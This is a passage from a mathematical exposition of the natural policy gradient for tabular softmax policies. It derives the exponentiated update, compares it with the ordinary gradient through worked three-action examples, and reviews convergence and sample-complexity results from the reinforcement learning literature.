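| A | 0.05 | +0.775 | 2.171 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| B | 0.35 | +0.275 | 1.317 | 0.461 | 0.440 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.225 | 0.799 | 0.479 | 0.457 |

The products add up to 1.048, the normaliser, and the average reward rises from 0.225 to 0.323. The logit of A now rises 2.8 times as fast as that of B, whereas under the ordinary gradient it rises more slowly than B's. B still gains more probability, 9 percentage points to A's 5, because multiplying a small probability by 2 adds less than multiplying a larger one by 1.26.

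Kakade's 2001 paper contains the ideas behind this rule but not the formula. After describing the two-state experiment, Kakade remarked that the natural gradient for a table-lookup policy weights all states equally, which evens out learning between them. Agarwal and colleagues credit Kakade with the exponential form, state it as Lemma 5.1 of their 2019 paper and prove it in an appendix.

In their version the exponent is $\eta A/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They measure state frequencies as shares that add to one, which leaves a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the gradient but not in the Fisher matrix. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, treat the undiscounted case, which is usual for language models. They use expected numbers of visits in both the gradient and the Fisher matrix, so the extra factor disappears.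 Without a discount, the number of visits to a state can be infinite, so they count only visits to states that the policy eventually leaves for good. They prove that these states are the same for every policy that gives every action a positive probability, as a softmax policy does.

### Why the logit changes are not unique

The equation $w-\bar w = A$ has solutions other than $w=A$. Adding a constant $c(s)$ to every $w(s,a)$ in a state raises the average $\bar w(s)$ by the same amount, so $A + c$ is also a solution. All these solutions give the same policy, because $e^{\eta c(s)}$ multiplies both the numerator and the normaliser. This is also why the Fisher matrix has no inverse. The pseudoinverse selects the solution with the smallest sum of squares, whose entries add to zero in each state.

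| Logit changes for A, B and C | Source | Sum of products before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5, 0, −0.5 | Pseudoinverse | 0.796 |
| +0.775, +0.275, −0.225 | Advantages | 1.048 |
| +1, +0.5, 0 | Rewards | 1.313 |

Dividing by the sum gives 0.104, 0.440 and 0.457 in every row. Strictly, the pseudoinverse changes the logits by $\eta A$ plus a constant for each state, while Lemma 5.1 gives the change as $\eta A$ alone. Agarwal and colleagues point this out in their proof and set the constant to zero because it does not affect the policy.

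Action-values work as well as advantages for the same reason, since the two differ by a constant in each state. Lee and Ryu write the update with action-values throughout. Immediate rewards can replace them only if nothing happens after the action, as in the example or when a complete response counts as one action. In chess, immediate rewards would provide no training signal for any move before the last.

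Kakade's alternative to the pseudoinverse, adding a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the identity matrix to $F$, makes the cancellation inexact. Solving the new equation gives

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\epsilon}\,\big(A(s,a)+\bar w(s)\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the fraction is close to 1 for common actions. It is one half for a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the policy's experience, and about 1% for a pair that makes up 0.001%. So for very rare actions, the logit change is almost proportional to the action's frequency, as under the ordinary gradient.

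### The same rule from a KL penalty

The second derivation does not use logits or the Fisher matrix. In each state, it chooses the new probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,A(a) \;-\; \frac1\eta\sum_a\pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The first term is the new policy's average advantage, measured with the old policy's advantages. In a task with one state, it equals the gain in expected reward. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy, and a larger $\eta$ makes the penalty weaker. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities add to one, the derivative with respect to $\pi'(a)$ is zero when

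$$A(a) - \frac1\eta\left(\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}+1\right)-\lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log\pi'(a) = \log\pi(a)+\eta A(a)$ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives the exponentiated update again.

To confirm that this is a maximum, let $\pi^*$ be the policy from the formula. Since $\eta A(a) = \log\big(Z\pi^*(a)/\pi(a)\big)$, the quantity to maximise equals

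$$\frac1\eta\log Z - \frac1\eta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

which is largest when $\pi' = \pi^*$. In the example, the gain in reward is 0.098 and the divergence is 0.051. The difference, 0.047, is the logarithm of the normaliser, 1.048.

This result allows a fair comparison with the ordinary gradient, whose step sizes are on a different scale. No policy within a KL divergence of 0.051 from the old one has an average reward above 0.323, since such a policy would also do better on the penalised objective. An ordinary gradient step of size 2.83 moves the policy equally far but gives an average reward of only 0.309.

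The agreement between the derivations is closer than one would expect. Kakade and Brantley obtain the natural gradient by replacing the expected reward with a linear approximation and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, which are accurate only for short steps. The penalised problem uses the exact divergence, yet for a tabular policy its solution is the same at every step size. If $\Delta$ is the list of logit changes in a one-state task, the derivative of the exact objective with respect to $\Delta$ is

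$$F_{\Delta}\left(A-\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right),$$

where $F_\Delta$ is the Fisher matrix of the new policy. The approximate objective has the same derivative except that it uses the Fisher matrix of the old policy. Both derivatives are zero at $\Delta = \eta A$, however long the step.

The exponential depends on the order of the policies in the divergence. If the penalty is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')$ instead, the solution is $\pi'(a) = \pi(a)/(c-\eta A(a))$ for some constant $c$, which has no exponential. With $\eta = 1$, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.143, 0.412 and 0.445. The two penalties lead to nearly the same policy for short steps, because the Fisher matrix approximates both.

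Repeating the penalised maximisation is called policy mirror descent. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) describes the natural policy gradient for softmax policies as the special case that measures distance with the KL divergence. Other distances give other update rules. If the penalty is half the squared difference between the old and new probabilities, a step of size 0.1 in the example adds 0.05 to the probability of A, leaves B unchanged and subtracts 0.05 from C. These amounts depend only on the rewards, so they would be the same whether A started at 1% or 30%. The KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so using it as the penalty multiplies each probability by a factor instead of adding an amount to it.

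In a task with many states, policy mirror descent maximises an approximation of the expected reward, minus a penalty. The approximation uses the old policy's advantages, which are calculated as if the old policy chose all the later actions. The new policy changes those choices too, so the trainer has to recompute the advantages after each step.

### Multiplicative weights

The rule also appears in online learning, the study of repeated decisions with feedback after each round. In the multiplicative weights method, which Agarwal and colleagues trace to Freund and Schapire in 1997, a learner assigns a probability to each of several options. After each round, it is given the gain each option would have produced, multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of the step size times that gain, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The natural policy gradient for a tabular policy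 amounts to running one such learner in every state, with the current advantages as the gains.

Reinforcement learning researchers had used this construction before Lemma 5.1. In 2009, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour built an algorithm that uses one learner per state, for tasks whose rewards change over time. Agarwal and colleagues note that a special case of this algorithm is equivalent to the natural policy gradient with a softmax policy. They also say the rule is the same as a mirror-descent algorithm that Geist and colleagues published in 2019.

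In online learning, an opponent may choose the gains, and the theory bounds the learner's losses whatever the opponent does. In reinforcement learning, the gains in one state depend on the policy's actions in other states. A bound that holds for arbitrary gains still applies, so proofs about the natural policy gradient often borrow from online learning.

The connection has also led to new algorithms. In *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2021) started from an online-learning method and arrived at an exponentiated update. Before each update, their algorithm makes a noisy estimate of the action-values, relying on the noise to average out over many updates. Agarwal and colleagues use many more samples to make each estimate accurate. Under Wei and colleagues' assumptions, the total shortfall in reward over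 $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ with their approach and at best as $T^{3/4}$ with Agarwal and colleagues' approach.

### Is the new policy a softmax over advantages?

A common shorthand for the rule is that the new policy is a softmax over advantages. The shorthand is right about how the advantages change the odds between two actions:

$$\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi'(b)} = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\;e^{\eta\,(A(a)-A(b))}.$$

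In the example, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. The shorthand leaves out the old odds, which were 1 to 7. A softmax over the advantages alone would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, whereas the rule gives 0.104, 0.440 and 0.457. The two agree only if the old policy is uniform. In general, the new policy is a softmax over $\log\pi(a)+\eta A(a)$.

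The old policy loses its influence if the trainer also rewards entropy. Adding $\tau$ times the entropy of the new policy to the penalised objective changes the solution to

$$\pi'(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}\;e^{\eta Q(a)/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

As $\eta$ grows, the exponent on the old probability approaches zero and the new policy approaches a plain softmax over $Q(a)/\tau$. Liu and colleagues call this limit soft policy iteration. Agarwal and colleagues use the same name for the exponentiated update itself, which keeps the old policy as a factor at any finite step size. The shared name may be one source of the confusion.

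### Short, long and repeated steps

For a short step, $e^{\eta A}$ is close to $1+\eta A$, which is the factor in Kakade's third theorem. The normaliser is then close to 1, because the advantages average to zero. In the example, the linear and exponential factors give probabilities that differ by less than 0.0002 with a step size of 0.1. Above a step size of 4.4, the linear factor would make the probability of C negative, while the exponential factor is always positive.

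An infinitely long natural gradient step for a tabular policy is a step of ordinary policy iteration, by Kakade's second theorem. If several actions tie for the largest advantage, policy iteration allows any split of the probability among them, and the exponentiated update splits it in proportion to their old probabilities.

Repeated updates add up in the exponent. Lee and Ryu give the policy after steps $0$ to $k$ as

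$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{k}\eta_i\,Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)\Big).$$

In a one-state task the action-values are fixed rewards, so ten steps of size 1 have exactly the same effect as one step of size 10.

| Steps of size 1 | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.440 |
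| 3 | 0.317 | 0.494 | 0.189 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 0.604 | 0.347 | 0.049 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.954 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.977 |

The probability of B first rises and then falls. B earns 0.5, so its advantage becomes negative once the average reward passes 0.5, between the second and third steps.

The initial policy remains as a factor throughout, but a low starting probability delays an action's rise relatively little. A overtakes C once the step sizes add up to $\log(0.60/0.05)$, about 2.5. If A had started a million times less likely, the required total would be 13.8 higher. This calculation assumes the trainer knows the reward of A from the start, even though the policy almost never takes A.

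In tasks with many states, the exponent adds up the action-values of successive policies. Early action-values stay in the sum even after the policy has improved. For example, if a game-playing program gave a move a low value because it played endgames poorly, that value keeps the move's probability down until later updates outweigh it.

### The conditions behind the formula

The exact formula depends on three conditions:

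- Each state-action pair has its own logit. Otherwise the Fisher matrix does not have the simple block form, and the trainer cannot change each logit by a separate amount.
- The trainer knows the exact advantage of every action, including actions that the policy did not take.
- The normaliser covers every action, because an increase in one probability has to come from the others.

A tabular policy meets the last condition automatically because the softmax function computes the sum. A language model also meets it for single tokens, because it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, but it does not compute this sum over complete responses.

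Treating each token as an action and treating the whole response as one action give different exponentiated updates, although their ordinary gradients are the same. The advantages of the tokens in a response add up to the response's reward minus the value of the prompt. Updating every token therefore multiplies the response's probability by $e^{\eta(r-V)}$, as updating the whole response does, but divides by a separate normaliser at each token instead of one normaliser for the prompt.

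Suppose a model begins its response with X or Y, each half the time. After X, it earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the next token. After Y, it always earns 0.5. X and Y both have an advantage of zero, so the token update leaves their probabilities at 0.5. With a step size of 1, the response update raises the probability of X to 0.53, because the exponential adds more weight to the response that earns 1 than it removes from the response that earns 0. The difference between the two updates shrinks with the square of the step size.

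Language models don't meet the first condition under either reading because their logits share weights, so the natural gradient gives only a best fit to the advantages. In the earlier example, the shared parameter $\theta$ is added once to the score of A, twice to the score of B and not at all to the score of C. A natural step of size 1 raises $\theta$ by 0.261.

| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
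| Old policy | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.225 |
| Separate logits | 0.104 | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.323 |
| One shared parameter | 0.052 | 0.470 | 0.478 | 0.287 |

The best action hardly gains, because any increase in its score raises B's score by twice as much. Agarwal and colleagues show that when scores are linear in the parameters, as they are here, the update still has the exponential form, with fitted advantages in place of the true ones. Wei and colleagues restate Lemma 5.1 for such policies with the true advantages in the exponent, which is correct only if the fit has no error.

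Using action-values instead of advantages can also change the update. Agarwal and colleagues consider a variant, Q-NPG, that fits the action-values directly and does not subtract the average from the features. It matches the natural policy gradient if the fit is perfect. In the shared-parameter example, it would raise $\theta$ by 0.276 instead of 0.261. Adding 1 to every reward does not change which policies are better, but it would increase that step to 0.793, because the fit has no constant term and has to use $\theta$ to account for the higher rewards.

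For a neural network, the scores are not linear in the parameters. The natural gradient still fits the advantages, using the derivatives of the scores as features, but those derivatives change as the parameters change. The exponentiated update with fitted advantages is therefore also an approximation, accurate for short steps.

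## What the natural gradient gains when every advantage is known

Even when every advantage is known, the ordinary gradient is slow to raise the probability of a rare good action, because it scales each logit's change by the action's probability. In the three-action example, one ordinary step of size 1 raises A's probability from 0.05 to only about 0.054, compared with 0.104 for a natural step. A very long ordinary step would put nearly all the probability on B instead of A.

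### Repeated steps

If the trainer recomputes the gradient after every step, the policy eventually reaches A, but it first spends many steps favoring B. The table shows this for the ordinary rule with steps of size 1.

| Ordinary steps | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.448 |
| 20 | 0.104 | 0.807 | 0.089 | 0.508 |
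| 30 | 0.230 | 0.704 | 0.067 | 0.581 |
| 40 | 0.695 | 0.265 | 0.040 | 0.828 |
| 50 | 0.901 | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.942 |

The ordinary rule takes 20 steps to bring A to 0.104. A overtakes B after 36 steps, compared with 4 under the natural rule. The average reward reaches 0.977 after about 70 steps, compared with 10 under the natural rule.

These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. The natural gradient is initially five times as long as the ordinary gradient, so a trainer could reasonably give the ordinary rule a larger step size. But the ordinary rule's detour, in which the odds of A against B fall from 1:7 to about 1:10 over the first ten steps, comes from the direction of the steps, and a trainer who takes shorter steps follows nearly the same path.

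The detour gets much longer if A starts out rarer. While the policy takes B almost every time, each ordinary step changes the log-odds of A against B by about $\pi(A)-\pi(C)/2$, so the odds keep falling until C is less than twice as likely as A. This takes a long time because C's logit also moves in proportion to its probability, which makes C disappear slowly. After $t$ steps, the probability of C has fallen roughly as $1/t$ and that of A as $1/\sqrt t$, so for a small starting probability $p$ the detour lasts on the order of $1/p^2$ steps. Under the natural rule, each step multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{0.5}$ however rare A is, so making A ten times rarer adds about five steps.

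Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran a similar example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.4. When the actions started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the ordinary gradient came close to the best policy within 100 steps. When they started at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. The natural rule would make the best action the most likely after 41 steps from that second starting point, with the same step size.

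### A bound that does not grow with the task

Theorem 5.3 of Agarwal and colleagues limits how many steps the natural rule needs in any task with finitely many states and actions. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a tabular policy that starts out uniform, and exact advantages for every action in every state. With $K$ actions and a discount factor $\gamma$, the shortfall from the best possible value after $T$ steps satisfies

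$$V^* - V^{(T)} \le \frac{\log K}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,T}.$$

The step size $\eta$ follows their convention, in which the exponent of the update is $\eta A/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof is easiest to follow in a task with one state and no discounting. Taking logarithms in the exponentiated update gives $\eta A_t(a) = \log\pi_{t+1}(a)-\log\pi_t(a)+\log Z_t$ for every action. For the best action $a^*$, the advantage is exactly the current shortfall, so

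$$\text{shortfall}_t = \frac{\log\pi_{t+1}(a^*)-\log\pi_t(a^*)}{\eta}+\frac{\log Z_t}{\eta}.$$

In the first step of the three-action example, the shortfall of 0.775 splits into 0.728 and 0.047. A large shortfall therefore means that the best action's log-probability is about to rise a lot, or that the normaliser is large. Neither can go on for long:

- Over $T$ steps, the rises in log-probability add up to at most $\log(1/\pi_0(a^*))$, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. For a uniform starting policy this limit is $\log K$.
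- Each $\log Z_t/\eta$ is at most the reward gained in that step, since it equals the gain minus the KL penalty. These terms therefore add up to at most 1, the largest possible total gain.

The $T$ shortfalls sum to at most $\log K/\eta+1$. Because advantages average to zero, $\log Z_t$ is never negative, so the reward never falls and the latest shortfall is no larger than the average. Dividing the limit on the sum by $T$ gives the bound. The bound can be loose. For ten steps of size 1 in the example, with $\log(1/0.05)$ in place of $\log K$, it is 0.40, while the actual shortfall is 0.023.

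With many states, the performance difference lemma expresses the shortfall as the total of the current advantages over the states that the best policy visits. The same two sums appear, averaged over those states. The first is at most $\log K$ in each state, so its average is at most $\log K$ however many states there are. The second sum needs one more step, because the gain in value depends on the states that the new policy visits. A policy spends at least a share $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time in the state where it starts, which contributes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The largest possible value contributes a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

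The number of actions appears only in $\log K/\eta$, so a larger step size can offset it. If $\eta$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^2\log K$, the first term is no larger than the second, and the rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most

$$T = \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}$$

steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 2,000 steps for ten actions or ten million, but the required step size rises from 0.023 to 0.161. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, prove that the number of actions matters if the step size stays fixed. In tasks that last $H$ time steps, the exact rule with a step size of $1/H$ needs at least $H^2\log K/(128\varepsilon)$ updates in the worst case.

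If each complete response is treated as a single action, $10^{5000}$ possible responses give a $\log K$ of about 11,513. Liu and colleagues restate the theorem for any starting policy, replacing $\log K$ with the KL divergence between an optimal policy and the starting policy. Pretraining reduces this term. If any correct response earns a reward of 1 and the pretrained model answers correctly once in a thousand tries, the divergence can be as small as $\log 1000$, about 6.9.

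Unlike the ordinary gradient, the natural rule also does not depend on how often the policy visits each state. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states with a reward at the far end, where one of four actions leads towards it. Suppose the policy takes this action less than a quarter of the time in every state. For a chain of 600 states, the gradient with respect to the probabilities is then shorter than $10^{-71}$, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the best value. An exact natural step updates the states next to the reward at full size even if the policy almost never reaches them, and the improvement then spreads back along the chain. By Theorem 5.3, the shortfall is at most 10 after about 72,000 steps.

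### How slow the ordinary gradient can be

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient for a tabular softmax policy eventually reaches the optimum, provided that training starts from every state with some probability and the steps are small enough. They gave no rate and conjectured that it could be exponentially slow. Mei and colleagues supplied a rate. For one state, rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most

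$$\frac{5}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives the best action at any point in training. The order, $1/t$, is the same as in Theorem 5.3. The constants are very different. From a uniform start $c$ is at least $1/K$, so the bound is $5K^2/t$, while the number of actions enters the natural rule's bound only through its logarithm.

An upper bound may be loose. In the three-action example, $c$ is 0.05, so the bound guarantees a shortfall of 0.023 only after about 87,000 steps, but the ordinary rule reaches it in fewer than 200. A better upper bound for one algorithm therefore does not prove that it is faster than another, unless someone also shows that the other can be as slow as its own bound allows. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) make this objection to earlier comparisons in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*.

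They then show this. For small step sizes and discount factors above 0.96, they construct tasks with $S$ states and at most three actions per state in which the ordinary gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The trainer knows the gradient exactly, the policy starts out uniform, and training starts equally often from every state. The difficulty is therefore neither noise nor a bad starting point.

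The tasks contain a chain of key states in which learning one state depends on having learned earlier ones. Until the policy has learned the earlier states, the ordinary gradient pushes it towards the wrong action in the later ones, and it must then recover from giving the right action a very low probability. The time to learn a state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time to learn the state two places earlier. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. Li and colleagues contrast this with Theorem 5.3, whose bound for the natural rule grows only as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and does not depend on the number of states.

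Rewarding entropy is another remedy. Mei and colleagues show that it makes the ordinary gradient converge geometrically, meaning that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall, but the target is slightly different. With an entropy weight of 0.1 in the three-action example, the policy converges to probabilities of 0.993 for A and 0.007 for B and earns 0.997. The rate they guarantee still depends on the probability of the policy's rarest action.

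### Geometric rates

Once the natural rule is near the optimum, it converges much faster than the bound in Theorem 5.3. Suppose the best action is better than the next one by $\Delta$. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the odds of the second-best action against the best by $e^{-\eta\Delta}$, and the shortfall soon shrinks by the same factor per step. In the three-action example $\Delta$ is 0.5, so with $\eta = 1$ each step eventually removes 39% of the remaining shortfall.

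The ordinary gradient cannot converge at a geometric rate with a constant step size. As the policy approaches the optimum, both the advantage of the best action and the probabilities of the others approach zero, so the updates shrink. Mei and colleagues prove for one state that the shortfall eventually stays above $\Delta^2/(6t)$ when the step size is at most 1. Liu and colleagues prove that no constant step size can improve on the order $1/t$. They also show that lengthening the steps as the updates shrink restores a geometric rate, so the natural gradient's faster convergence here comes from the length of its steps as well as their direction.

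Khodadadian and colleagues proved the natural rule's fast rate near the optimum in 2022. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) cites a later proof that $e^{-\eta\Delta}$ is the exact long-run factor per step. Liu and colleagues extended geometric convergence to the whole of training, for any constant step size. With two actions that earn 1 and 0, they obtain an exact formula:

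$$\text{shortfall}_{t+1} = \frac{\text{shortfall}_t}{1+\pi_t(a^*)\,(e^{\eta}-1)}.$$

A rare best action slows the natural rule too. With a step size of 1, a step removes 8% of the shortfall when the best action has a probability of 0.05, and 63% when its probability is close to 1. The shortfall therefore falls slowly at first, although the best action's log-odds rise at a constant speed.

Geometric convergence is compatible with the lower bound of $H^2\log K/(128\varepsilon)$ updates because $\Delta$ can be arbitrarily small. For any given number of updates, Barua and Khodadadian construct a task whose actions are so similar that the rule has not yet separated them. Theorem 5.3 holds for every value of $\Delta$, but the geometric rate is useful only if $\Delta$ is not too small.

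Increasing the step size at every iteration gives geometric rates that do not depend on $\Delta$. Lee and Ryu prove such a rate for the undiscounted setting, which is usual in language-model training. Let $\vartheta$ be the largest value, over all states, of the best policy's expected number of visits to a state divided by the probability of starting there. If each step size is at least $\vartheta/(\vartheta-1)$ times the previous one, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $(1-1/\vartheta)^t$. The trainer has to know $\vartheta$ to set this schedule, but $\vartheta$ depends on the best policy, which the trainer is trying to find.

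Barua and Khodadadian's *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids this problem for tasks of a fixed length $H$, in which the policy can behave differently at each time step. Their schedule multiplies the step size by $H/(H-1)$ at each update, so it requires only the length of the task. In the best case, each update multiplies the bound on the shortfall by $1-1/H$. For a task of 1,000 time steps, the bound would halve about every 700 updates. With a large enough constant step size, they prove that the shortfall after $T$ updates is at most $2H^2/T$, and they leave open whether the square of $H$ is necessary for every constant step size.

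### Counting samples instead of steps

All of these results assume that the trainer is given the exact advantages without having to estimate them. A second group of theorems gives the number of observations needed to estimate them. Most assume a generative model, a simulator that the trainer can set to any state and action to see what happens next. This is much stronger access than an agent has when it learns from its own attempts, because the simulator can show the results of actions that the policy almost never takes.

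Lee and Ryu use such a simulator to run many attempts from every state-action pair and average their rewards. Their guarantee needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples with a constant step size and $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a growing one. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the first figure by 32 and the second by 4.

The sample-complexity paper by Barua and Khodadadian gives the sharpest result. The trainer knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and can use the simulator to draw a random next state after any state, action and time step. Each update works backwards from the end of the task. At each time step, the algorithm draws several next states for every state-action pair, averages their estimated values, adds the known reward, and applies the exponentiated update. It then uses the improved policy to estimate values one time step earlier. In one version, both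 the number of draws and the step size double with every update, so the update becomes more sensitive to differences in value only as the estimates become more accurate.

With $S$ states, $K$ actions and $H$ time steps, the number of queries needed is of order

$$\frac{S K H^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than such factors, even if it chooses its queries adaptively and remembers everything. Their hard tasks have one state that pays a reward at every remaining time step, and every action has a small chance of leading there. In each other state, one action may have a slightly higher chance than the rest. To find it, an algorithm has to test every action in every state at every time step, which is why the count grows with $S$, $K$ and $H$.

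So the natural rule can use data almost as efficiently as any method, but this does not show that many small natural steps are the best way to learn. Barua and Khodadadian note that if the trainer chooses $\varepsilon$ in advance, a single backward pass with enough samples and a very large step size needs the same order of queries. Such an update is close to choosing the action with the highest estimated value at each time step, which is ordinary planning.

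| Source | Result for the natural rule | What the trainer has |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps | Every exact advantage |
| Liu and colleagues | Geometric rate at any constant step size | Every exact advantage |
| Lee and Ryu | Order $1/\varepsilon$ steps, or a geometric rate with growing steps | Every exact action-value, without discounting |
| Lee and Ryu | Order $1/\varepsilon^5$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples | A simulator that can start from any state and action |
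| Barua and Khodadadian, July 2026 | $2H^2/\varepsilon$ steps, or a geometric rate with growing steps | Known rewards and transition probabilities |
| Barua and Khodadadian, later paper | Order $SKH^4/\varepsilon^2$ queries, apart from logarithms | Known rewards and a simulator of transitions |

*Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* studies learning from a continuing stream of experience, where the trainer cannot jump to a state of its choice. It cites a result that a related method, which learns from its own policy's actions, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples.

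Barua and Khodadadian's query count rests on assumptions that are almost the reverse of those that hold in language-model training. Under the token reading, the transitions are known, since the model appends the token it chose, and the reward of a response is unknown until someone scores it. A trainer can restart a language model from any half-written response, so a simulator exists. But the states are all possible beginnings of a response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion beginnings of two tokens. Testing every token after each of them would take $10^{15}$ queries.

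### The cost of a step

For a tabular policy with known advantages, a natural step is no harder to compute than an ordinary one, because the trainer only adds a multiple of the advantage to each logit. Computing the advantages takes more work. After each update, a trainer who knows the rewards and transition probabilities has to solve one value equation per state, then calculate an action-value for every state-action pair. The total computation therefore grows with the number of states even when the number of steps does not.

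A trainer who knows every advantage also has better options than either gradient. In a one-state task, the trainer can pick the action with the largest advantage. In a task of $H$ time steps, policy iteration with exact action-values finds the best policy in at most $H$ rounds, because the first round gets the last decision right, the second gets the second-to-last right, and so on. The exact setting isolates a weakness of the ordinary gradient that remains even with perfect information, but it is not a realistic test of how quickly either rule learns. Li and colleagues take their result to indicate why PPO and TRPO work well in practice. That inference also assumes that these methods stay close to the natural gradient, and that the natural gradient keeps its lead when these methods have to estimate advantages from samples.

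Shared parameters also weaken the guarantee. The trainer then has to fit the advantages or action-values, as in Kakade's linear fit. For Q-NPG, the variant that fits action-values, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for policies whose scores are linear in the parameters. The bound's main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/T$, so halving it takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many. Two more terms account for errors in the fit, and more steps do not remove them. One comes from limited data, and the other from action-values that no setting of the parameters can match.

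Both error terms grow with the square root of the number of actions. For a one-state task with $K$ actions, the second is $2\sqrt K$ times the typical error of the best fit, with all actions weighted equally. With 100,000 actions the multiplier is 632, so a typical error of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.63 in reward. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss may be far smaller. But the bound counts errors on every action equally, while the fit gives very little weight to actions the policy almost never takes.

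## What goes wrong when only sampled actions are observed

In trial-and-error training, the trainer sees a reward only for the action the policy took, and has to estimate the natural gradient from that one reward. The standard estimate is right on average, but it can push the policy permanently towards the wrong action, even when there are only two actions.

### The natural gradient from one draw

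Suppose a tabular policy with one state takes action $a$ and earns $r(a)$. With a baseline $b$, the ordinary gradient estimate is $r(a)-b$ times a list with $1-\pi(a)$ for the logit of $a$ and $-\pi(c)$ for that of any other action $c$. The natural gradient estimate requires logit changes $w$ that give this list when multiplied by the Fisher matrix. As before, $(Fw)(c) = \pi(c)\,(w(c)-\bar w)$. Setting $w(a)=1/\pi(a)$ and every other entry to zero makes the average $\bar w$ equal to 1, and the product is then $1-\pi(a)$ for $a$ and $-\pi(c)$ for the others, as required. The update is therefore

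$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a+\eta\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)},$$

with all other logits unchanged. The policy takes $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, which cancels the division, so the average change in each logit is $\eta\,(r(a)-b)$. If $b$ is the policy's value, this is the exact natural step, $\eta A(a)$.

The table shows the three possible updates in the running example, with a step size of 1 and the value, 0.225, as the baseline.

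| Sampled action | Chance | Change in its logit | New A | New B | New C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +15.5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| B | 0.35 | +0.786 | 0.035 | 0.542 | 0.423 | 0.306 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.375 | 0.062 | 0.431 | 0.508 | 0.277 |
| Exact step | | | 0.104 | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.323 |

One draw of A leaves the other two actions with a combined probability of about four in a million. A draw of B lowers the probability of A, although A is the best action. The average rewards after the three possible draws, weighted by the probability of each draw, come to 0.323. This happens to match the average reward after the exact step, but no single draw gives a policy close to the exact one.

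The variance of the estimate contains the term $A(a)^2/\pi(a)$ for each action. This term grows without limit if the action's probability approaches zero but its advantage does not. In the example, the variance is about 16 times the squared length of the exact natural step, and nearly all of it comes from action A. For the ordinary gradient with the same baseline, the variance is about 1.5 times the squared length of the exact step.

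### How a policy locks onto the wrong action

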